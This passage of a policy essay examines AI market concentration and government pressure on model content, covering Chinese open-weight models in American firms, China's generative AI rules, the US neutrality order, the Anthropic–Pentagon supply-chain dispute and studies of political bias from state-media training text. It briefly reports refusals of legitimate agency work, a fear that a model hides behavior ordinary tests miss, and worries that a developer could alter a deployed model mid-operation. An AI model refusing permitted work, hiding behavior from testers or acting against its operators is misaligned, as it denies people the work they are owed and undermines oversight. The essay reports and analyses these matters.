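France's Mistral is a less encouraging case. Its Mistral Large was about five points behind GPT-4 in February 2024, but its Medium 3.5 was 19 points behind the leader in April 2026, even though the company had raised €1.7 billion the previous autumn and had support from the French state. A company in that position can still do good business with customers who want a European supplier or a small, cheap model, but Mistral's entry into the market has not threatened the companies at the frontier.

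### Chinese open-weight models in American companies

The strongest recent challenge to American incumbents in their home market has come from Chinese open-weight models, which are free to download. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on these models on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor programming tool. The committees' Republican chairmen concluded that American businesses choose the models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model offers the same combination of price and performance.

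Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere use Chinese models for substantial work. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so their choices would not appear in market shares based on developers' revenue. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, and this became public only when an outside developer identified the Moonshot model.

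OpenAI and Anthropic sell programming tools that compete with Anysphere's Cursor. A company that depends on its competitors for models has good reason to want one it can download and keep.

DoorDash also estimated for the committees that it would need about six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could replace most of the others almost immediately. The chairmen compare the models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. DoorDash's answer suggests that most AI models are much easier to remove than that equipment, provided the company knows where it uses them. For the same reason, many companies could presumably leave an American developer without great difficulty.

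The low prices may not last. The chairmen attribute them partly to state investment, subsidised computing and the copying of American models through fraudulent accounts. They also note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen recommend keeping Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Their security reasons include the possibility that a model behaves in ways that ordinary tests miss. Running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, but doesn't show whether the model has such hidden behavior.

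The ban would reduce competition. Three of the eight developers near the top in August were Chinese, so federal contractors would be left with five, all American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Contractors that rent models would lose less than those that want to download them, because Meta and Google already match Chinese prices at some levels of ability. Meta used to be the main American supplier of open weights but has kept its Muse models closed. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 143 on Epoch's index in June, below the 154 that DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored at the end of July.

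The effect could also spread beyond government work. Suppose a software company saves $1.5 million a year by using a Chinese model for private customers, but maintaining a separate version for federal customers would cost $2 million a year. The company would drop the Chinese model everywhere. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who warn that such scrutiny will raise costs for American companies and consumers. The economic argument is sound, though the newspaper has an obvious interest in making it.

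The chairmen also want a national effort to build American open-weight models. If it succeeded, it could restore the lost competition without the security risk. Congress would do better to set it up before the ban than after, because established developers would otherwise face less pressure in the meantime.

### Causes of concentration that need no state favour

In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan (2025) expects the industry to become less competitive even if governments do nothing. The simplest reason is training costs. If a model costs $5 billion to train, a developer with 500 million customers needs $10 from each to cover the cost, while one with 50 million needs $100. Korinek and Vipra describe the same economies of scale, which grow stronger as training becomes more expensive.

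Cloud ownership adds to the problem because Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to AI developers and also sell their own models. They can give their own teams first access to scarce chips, or offer a start-up good terms only if it agrees to a closer partnership. Corrigan writes that control of such bottlenecks lets established companies pick winners and losers, which R Street fears governments will do.

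The large technology companies also have data from their many users, and distribution that a newcomer would struggle to match. Google can offer Gemini to people who already use its search engine or an Android phone, and Microsoft can add an assistant to Office. Most people will not look for a slightly better assistant when the products they use already include one.

In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) point to another factor, the way the industry raises capital. In a circular financing deal, a chipmaker or cloud company invests in a developer, which spends much of the money on the investor's own products. The developer gets capital and the supplier gets a customer, but a start-up outside these partnerships gets neither. Gertz and Kilcrease are less sure than Corrigan about where the market is going, because much of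 the advantage of size could disappear if customers decide that cheap, "good enough" models meet most of their needs.

Some concentration may be useful. Corrigan cites research suggesting that competition encourages innovation up to a point and then discourages it, because firms with thin profits cannot afford risky projects. AT&T's telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs, which did much of the early work on semiconductors and lasers. But AT&T also held back the answering machine and the speakerphone for fear of harming its existing business, and data on prices and market shares would not have shown this. After an antitrust settlement in 1956 opened AT&T's patents to others, follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15 per cent.

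### Whether selection has had a visible effect

Timing helps to separate these causes from government favour. Ten of the eighteen record-setting models came out before June 2025, when the Department of Defense made its first large award to a frontier developer. By then, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had held the lead between them for more than two years, so programmes that began later cannot explain how they gained it.

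Later events also show little sign of an effect from the defence awards. Anthropic fell out with the department in early 2026 and took the overall lead on Epoch's index that June. Meta was not among the four companies that received awards, yet it began competing again in 2026 and cut prices sharply. Evidently, neither company needed federal favour to do this. xAI did receive an award, but it was slightly further behind the leaders in August 2026 than a year earlier.

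The gap between the three leaders and everyone else grew over that year, from 3.1 points to 5.2. The increase is hard to attribute to selection, because the gap had started growing before the awards could have mattered and the closest outsider in 2026, Moonshot, was Chinese. American controls on chip exports may have held Moonshot back. If so, the US government helped the incumbents by restricting their foreign rivals rather than by choosing among American firms.

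None of this shows that selection will be harmless. The first export packages date only from mid-November, and new records on Epoch's index have come about once every ten weeks, so there has hardly been time for a new record since then. Most of the discounted contracts with civilian agencies have not yet come up for renewal at full price. A small early advantage can also take years to grow into a large one, as Arthur's model shows.

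Even the longer data series is less informative than it seems. If an outsider had a 10 per cent chance of setting each new record, the three leaders would still have a 15 per cent chance of setting all eighteen. As with the Korean loans, the data also omit companies that were never founded because investors thought the government had already chosen the winners.

### Falling shares and rising debt

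The most serious threat to smaller developers at the end of 2026 may be a shortage of money. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Linford (*Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, 2026) puts the loss for the 100 largest companies on the exchange at about $1.8 trillion and links it to votes on data centres. Borrowing has also grown, and the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026 (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026).

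The cloud companies could probably cope with higher borrowing costs. An extra percentage point of interest on $300 billion costs $3 billion a year, which Google, Microsoft and Amazon could pay from the profits of their other businesses. Meta is in a similar position.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent. They have large revenues, but they also rely on investors to pay for computing power they have promised to buy. When valuations fall, that money costs them more. A developer worth $200 billion can raise $10 billion by selling a 5 per cent stake, but at a valuation of $100 billion it has to sell 10 per cent. A laboratory such as Thinking Machines, with less revenue and a short record, might find no investors.

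A long slump would therefore concentrate the market without any help from governments, so a rise in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in 2027 would not be enough to show that government selection had caused it. Newcomers might buy chips and data centres cheaply from bankrupt owners. But resistance to new data centres, which worried investors in November, would make existing ones more valuable, and this would favour the largest companies because they already have the most.

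Government support would also have the greatest effect on which developers survive during a slump. In the cost-of-capital example, one borrower paid four percentage points more than the other, but in a panic a developer without support may be unable to borrow at all. Guarantees for only OpenAI and Anthropic could then keep Google and a few other rich companies from taking over the market, but could also leave Thinking Machines competing against two more rivals that could not easily fail.

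## Laws, contracts and disputes through which governments press on model content

Governments already press AI developers over model content and refusals. Regulators can set rules for every model offered to the public, and agencies can set conditions for the models they buy. Officials can also complain, investigate or threaten without any written rule about content. Only the purchase conditions depend on the state being a customer, and even those can apply to every bidder. Most of this pressure doesn't involve a guarantee that the government could withdraw, but a developer that had survived a slump on government guarantees would have good reason to listen when an official complained about its model's answers.

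### China's rules for every public model

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August. They cover any company that offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. They must also prevent output that many other countries restrict, such as incitement to violence. A provider that discovers forbidden output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. Companies that only do research or use a model internally are exempt.

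Developers got some concessions. The April 2023 draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version calls for effective measures to improve accuracy, but it keeps the political prohibitions.

A provider whose service could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment. The provider samples each source of training data and drops any source in which more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful. It then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable.

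The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. A model that declined every political question would therefore fail. It has to give acceptable answers, and this requirement affects its values more than a list of banned words would.

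Chinese officials also run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were putting batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others. An employee of one company in Hangzhou said its model failed the first time for unclear reasons and took months to pass. Such vague standards encourage developers to make their models refuse or soften more answers than the law requires.

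By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services. The companies behind them complied because they would otherwise have had to stay out of the Chinese market. China is therefore the clearest case of state influence over model content, but little of that influence came from government selection of firms, since the rules already covered DeepSeek when it had no state shareholders. The measures also apply to services and not to downloaded files, so a developer can meet some of its obligations with filters that are not included in the download of an open-weight model.

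### The American order on ideological neutrality

President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed on 23 July 2025, applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. As an example, he cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures.

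The order contains two tests. The first requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

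That exception makes compliance fairly easy, because developers can disclose their judgements instead of removing them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget explained what agencies should ask vendors for. At a minimum, a vendor supplies its acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way for them to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask about post-training, system prompts, filters and the results of bias tests. Vendors do not normally have to hand over a model's parameters. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

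Neither the order nor the guidance includes a way to measure neutrality, so the results depend heavily on who applies the tests. For example, an accurate answer about the 2020 presidential election would contradict President Trump's claims. The truthfulness test should protect that answer, but the officials who judge whether it is truthful and neutral work for him.

The order's leverage comes from the government's purchases, which are small for now. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year from private customers, and a change to its public model would drive away enough of them to cut that revenue by 1 per cent. It would lose $200 million a year, and none of the 2025 defence awards could pay more than that in total. The developer would prefer to build a separate version for the government or lose the contract. The order could still affect the public model if maintaining two versions would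 cost more than the revenue lost by changing it.

Some firms may have begun responding to the order before the guidance was issued. OpenAI published a study of political bias in its models in October 2025, and Anthropic did the same in November. However, Anthropic had been training its models to be even-handed since early 2024, and Meta had said in April 2025, three months before the order, that leading models leaned left and that it was trying to correct this in Llama 4. It is unclear from the dates whether the firms were responding to the order, the election result or user complaints.

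Later contract terms went beyond neutrality. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department not to use models whose "ideological tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. In March, the General Services Administration proposed a clause for civilian contracts that would let agencies use an AI system for any lawful purpose and bar the system from refusing work because of the supplier's policies. A developer might have to retrain its model to meet such a clause.

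### Informal pressure and the law on coercion

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He complained that their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, and suggested that such answers might break the state's consumer-protection law. Missouri had not selected any of these companies, so Bailey's leverage came from his power to enforce a general law.

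The effects of government complaints about model answers are hard to establish. In February 2024, an Indian minister said that an answer from Google's Gemini about Prime Minister Narendra Modi had broken the law. A week later, his ministry advised developers to get permission before releasing unreliable models, but it dropped this demand within two weeks. Google meanwhile began limiting Gemini's answers about elections in India. The complaint may not have caused this change, because Google had announced in December 2023 that it would restrict election answers ahead of votes in several countries.

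American officials may criticise a speaker and urge others to shun it, but they may not threaten a company with legal trouble to suppress someone else's views. The leading case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2024. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, met executives of the Lloyd's insurance market. According to the NRA, she offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The justices held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment.

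Courts decide whether a communication is a threat by considering its wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient saw it as a threat, and whether it mentioned adverse consequences. Bailey had power over the companies and named a law they might have broken, but his demand for records was not an order to change an answer. An offer to close the investigation if the rankings changed would be much closer to what Vullo allegedly did.

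This protection has gaps. In 2025, an appeals court gave Vullo immunity from damages because it thought the law had not been clear enough in 2018. Ordinary users have an even harder time. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people who said federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove their posts lacked standing to sue, because they could not trace particular removals to particular officials. Someone who suspects that government pressure changed a chatbot's answers would face the same difficulty. The developer could sue, but will not if it has decided to comply. Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's answers are its developer's protected speech.

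A government has more freedom as a buyer. An agency that wants a chatbot to answer tax questions can insist that it express no political opinions, just as it can tell a printer what to put in a leaflet. But in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that contractors have some protection when officials punish them for their speech, in a case brought by a Kansas rubbish haulier who had criticised his county. In 2013 the Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule governed what they said outside the funded programme. By the same logic, an agency could probably dictate how its own chatbot behaves, but would have more trouble using the contract to change the version everyone else uses.

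### How the Anthropic dispute began

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military staff had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. Its terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department knew this when it gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

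In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the US Defense Department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the department asked for permission to put it to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet be trusted to kill autonomously, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if they could not agree.

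On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

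The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, which he called a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. A few hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Letters dated 3 March turned the announcement into two formal designations under different laws. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) described this as the first time an American company had received such a designation. The letters were narrower than Hegseth's post, since contractors could still use Claude outside their defence work.

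| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Products covered | Those for national security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
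| Latest ruling | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

The government got more leverage over Anthropic from the exclusion than from its 2025 agreement with the company. Cancelling the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years, while the company estimated that the government's full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the exclusion, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Judged by the earlier comparison of privileges at risk with the burden of complying, Anthropic had a strong reason to give in, but it refused.

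### Six months of rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. Lin (2026) stated explicitly that the department could still stop using Claude and find another supplier. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, called her decision "a disgrace".

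The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing the department's AI supply during a war. They also thought Anthropic had not shown that the designation was discouraging it from speaking. MeriTalk explained that after the ruling Anthropic could keep working with other agencies but not on defence contracts.

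On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal. In September, Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. This was true of the section 4713 designation, which was outside Lin's jurisdiction.

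The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation two to one on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

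### What the two sides argue

The government's case rests on Anthropic's control over Claude. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. He pointed out that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that, at the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said Anthropic wanted "an operational veto" and might have embedded restrictions that officials did not know about. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin discounted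 what the military must be able to demand from an essential supplier.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concedes that the department may choose its suppliers, but objects to the department using a law against sabotage to punish the company for a public disagreement. It points out that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the contract. Anthropic says that once Claude is running on a classified network, the company cannot change it, switch it off or see how people use it. The department also kept using Claude for up to six months after declaring it an urgent danger.

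The courts disagreed about how much this lack of access matters. Lin noted that the government had stopped defending its claim about a back door, and that officials and cloud companies test each new model before using it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, focused on future versions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he said the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and has to accept Anthropic's training each time it upgrades.

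They also disagreed about the motive. Katsas found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Lin thought the refusal could not explain the timing, because the department had accepted the two restrictions for nearly two years and first threatened a designation after the argument became public. Hegseth's announcement attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "ideology", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's hostility in the press among the reasons for the higher risk. The designation letters were dated 3 March, and on 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin relied partly on *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court had rejected the idea that pressure on a company's business relationships is unrelated to speech.

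The evidence that speech played a part is strong, because officials said so in writing. But the dispute over contract terms was also real, and Hegseth might have dropped Anthropic over it even if Amodei had kept quiet. He seems less likely to have barred every military contractor from doing business with the company in that case.

### Why a dispute over uses says little about values

The two restrictions at the centre of the dispute were contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on the department's networks. They limited what soldiers and intelligence officers could do with Claude, and nobody asked Anthropic to change how Claude answers the public's questions about immigration. Claude Gov was also separate from the commercial model. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention complained in 2025 that the commercial model was refusing some of its work, Anthropic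 arranged access suited to the agency.

However, officials did not treat uses and values separately. Trump called Anthropic "woke", and Hegseth's January memorandum dealt with ideological tuning and usage limits together. Anthropic also claimed that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint, but Lin, having already found retaliation, did not rule on that claim.

The D.C. Circuit's September ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) connects the dispute more closely to model values. Katsas described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution that includes respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". He treated the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude as part of the risk, and noted that they had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. He held that a company can "manipulate" a product in the legal sense even with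 "noble intentions".

Every frontier AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading the Secretary could try to designate any developer, although he would still have to show a risk to national security and that no less intrusive remedy was available. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She would have limited the law to deceptive and subversive acts. CCIA, the technology companies' trade association, warns of greater uncertainty for other contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

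The ruling covers only the department's supply chain, so it does not let officials dictate the public version of Claude. Its effect on model values would come from firms that change their training to avoid being treated as Anthropic was. Such changes might be hard to detect, particularly in versions that only the military uses.

### Influence over releases and research

Governments can also affect which models reach the public and when. President Trump issued an order on advanced models in 2026, "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security", but export control had the most visible effect on Anthropic's newest models that summer. The Commerce Department had used it to limit Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until June. A developer can refuse a contract clause by giving up the contract, but giving up every foreign customer is far more expensive, so it has a strong reason to satisfy the government's reviewers.

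Export controls are general law, although officials applied them here to named models. Anthropic had no privileged status for the government to withdraw, since the Pentagon was trying to exclude it at the time, but other parts of the government wanted its help. After Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April, White House officials discussed working with the company, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the model. A company whose product officials badly want can bargain with some of them while fighting others in court.

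The White House's request that OpenAI limit the launch of GPT 5.6 was less formal. Such a request needs no legal basis, and the company can refuse it. But OpenAI depends on the same administration for permits, contracts and export decisions, so it may not have felt entirely free to refuse.

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. According to a summary on the news site Digg, the agency wanted a small team to coordinate any further work with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate danger to the public.

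On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. These measures are at least partial cooperation, and the safeguards would affect what the public models refuse to do. But a developer might add such safeguards without being asked, to keep criminals from using its model to break into banks.

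The agency's leverage is also unclear. It has the expertise to judge how dangerous the weaknesses are, and it belongs to the same government that controls the companies' exports and contracts. Nobody has reported that it threatened either company. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories may make the same discoveries. If she is right, a pause by two American companies would delay public knowledge of the weaknesses without keeping them secret for long.

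## Tests of whether state pressure shows up in what models say

Letters, contracts and court records show that governments want to influence how AI models behave. Researchers test whether they have succeeded by asking models political questions and comparing the answers. Most of this work concerns China, and it leaves little doubt that Chinese models answer questions about Chinese politics differently than American models do. The reason is harder to establish, because training text alone could produce the same answers.

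### Questions about Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions. They took the questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages the Chinese government had blocked. Four models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (three versions of GPT and two of Meta's Llama 2). They put each question to most models in 100 separate conversations, in both Chinese and English.

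When Pan and Xu asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers and made more serious mistakes. Between 8 and 22 per cent of their responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

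Such a gap could have causes other than state pressure. Chinese developers use more Chinese text, and they may have had less money or been building for different customers. To check these explanations, Pan and Xu first compared languages. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. They then looked at 30 questions on topics that Chinese censors tolerate. The gap between the two countries' models was much narrower on these questions, which is hard to explain if the Chinese models were simply worse or more likely to refuse questions of any kind.

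Pan and Xu say that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before the 2023 rules on generative AI took effect. That fits the regulatory explanation, but ChatGLM also had academic origins, and a single model is weak evidence.

Refusals have since become a poorer measure, because newer Chinese models usually answer. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked more than 20 models hundreds of questions in five languages for the testing company Vals AI. An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, praised the government or sided with its authority. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but most other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed the official position instead. They could also be critical of China. When Ozerov asked Zhipu's GLM-5.3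 Flash whether China violates human rights, it began with "Yes" and listed the bodies that had documented the abuses.

The German developer Aleph Alpha published a harsher assessment in September 2026. It tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and judged only 17 to 41 per cent of the answers balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). The Center for a New American Security (2026) writes that ideological alignment with the Chinese Communist Party is deepening with every new model. Ozerov's results don't fit that claim well. The Vals AI chart seems to run from most to least pro-China, and it puts DeepSeek's R1 from early 2025 ahead of every newer model.

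A cautious model can also look like a censored one. To distinguish the two, *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compares how often models comply with requests involving harmless political claims and with requests involving 50 accurate claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten of the 19 models complied with the critical requests almost as often as with the harmless ones, or more often, so any caution they showed was not specific to China. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 per cent of the critical requests and 70 per cent of the harmless ones.

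### A rival government's tests

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

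The underlying percentages are less dramatic. On one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party claims in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

CAISI has an interest in the outcome because its parent, the Commerce Department, also runs the American export programme, whose packages compete with Chinese models abroad. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The published findings cover misleading Chinese claims but no American ones. However, both Pan and Xu and the company Aleph Alpha, which had no role in that programme, also found that Chinese models often avoid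 sensitive questions or follow the official line. CAISI's interest is therefore a better reason to doubt its emphasis than its basic finding.

In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model's average agreement with party talking points was about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese score was much the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1. Because the questions had changed, these scores cannot be compared with the earlier DeepSeek percentages. CAISI's next major test of a Chinese model covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports only on ability and cost.

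### State media in the training text

A government can influence a model without contacting its developer. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses six linked studies to trace how this happens.

The researchers began with CulturaX, an open collection of web text that includes about 189 million Chinese documents. They searched it for long runs of words that also appear in newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government or in Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes approved news. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, which is 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share that matched reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer that blocked those sites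 would still take in most of the material.

American companies don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested the companies' models indirectly. They took 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated news, gave the models the first ten words and asked for the rest. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and nearly 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Their training data probably included such news.

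Waight and colleagues then tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving Llama 2, an open-weight model, extra training on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in nearly 80 per cent of cases. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had less effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it was, while the version with the most training on scripted news called China a democratic country. This is the best causal evidence in the research, but Llama 2 is small and had previously been trained on little Chinese text, so the new text may have changed its answers more than it would change a frontier model's.

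Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a commercial model, the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine raters, who did not know which language each answer came from, judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. The pattern held for questions that real users had asked. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language, answers in that language were also more flattering to the government where the press was less free.

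The researchers have repeated the original study's Chinese comparison with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. *Model Audit*, a page on the study's companion site, reports that all nine still gave more favourable answers in Chinese. Ozerov found that even OpenAI's latest image model sometimes inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

The Chinese state has influenced models without a deal with their developers. It publishes a lot of consistent material for free and removes criticism written in the same language, and developers looking for cheap text collect what is left. OpenAI has no subsidy or contract from Beijing that officials could threaten to withdraw, and the Chinese government has blocked ChatGPT since 2023. Waight and colleagues think this influence has been unintentional so far, but they worry that governments will start to seek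 it.

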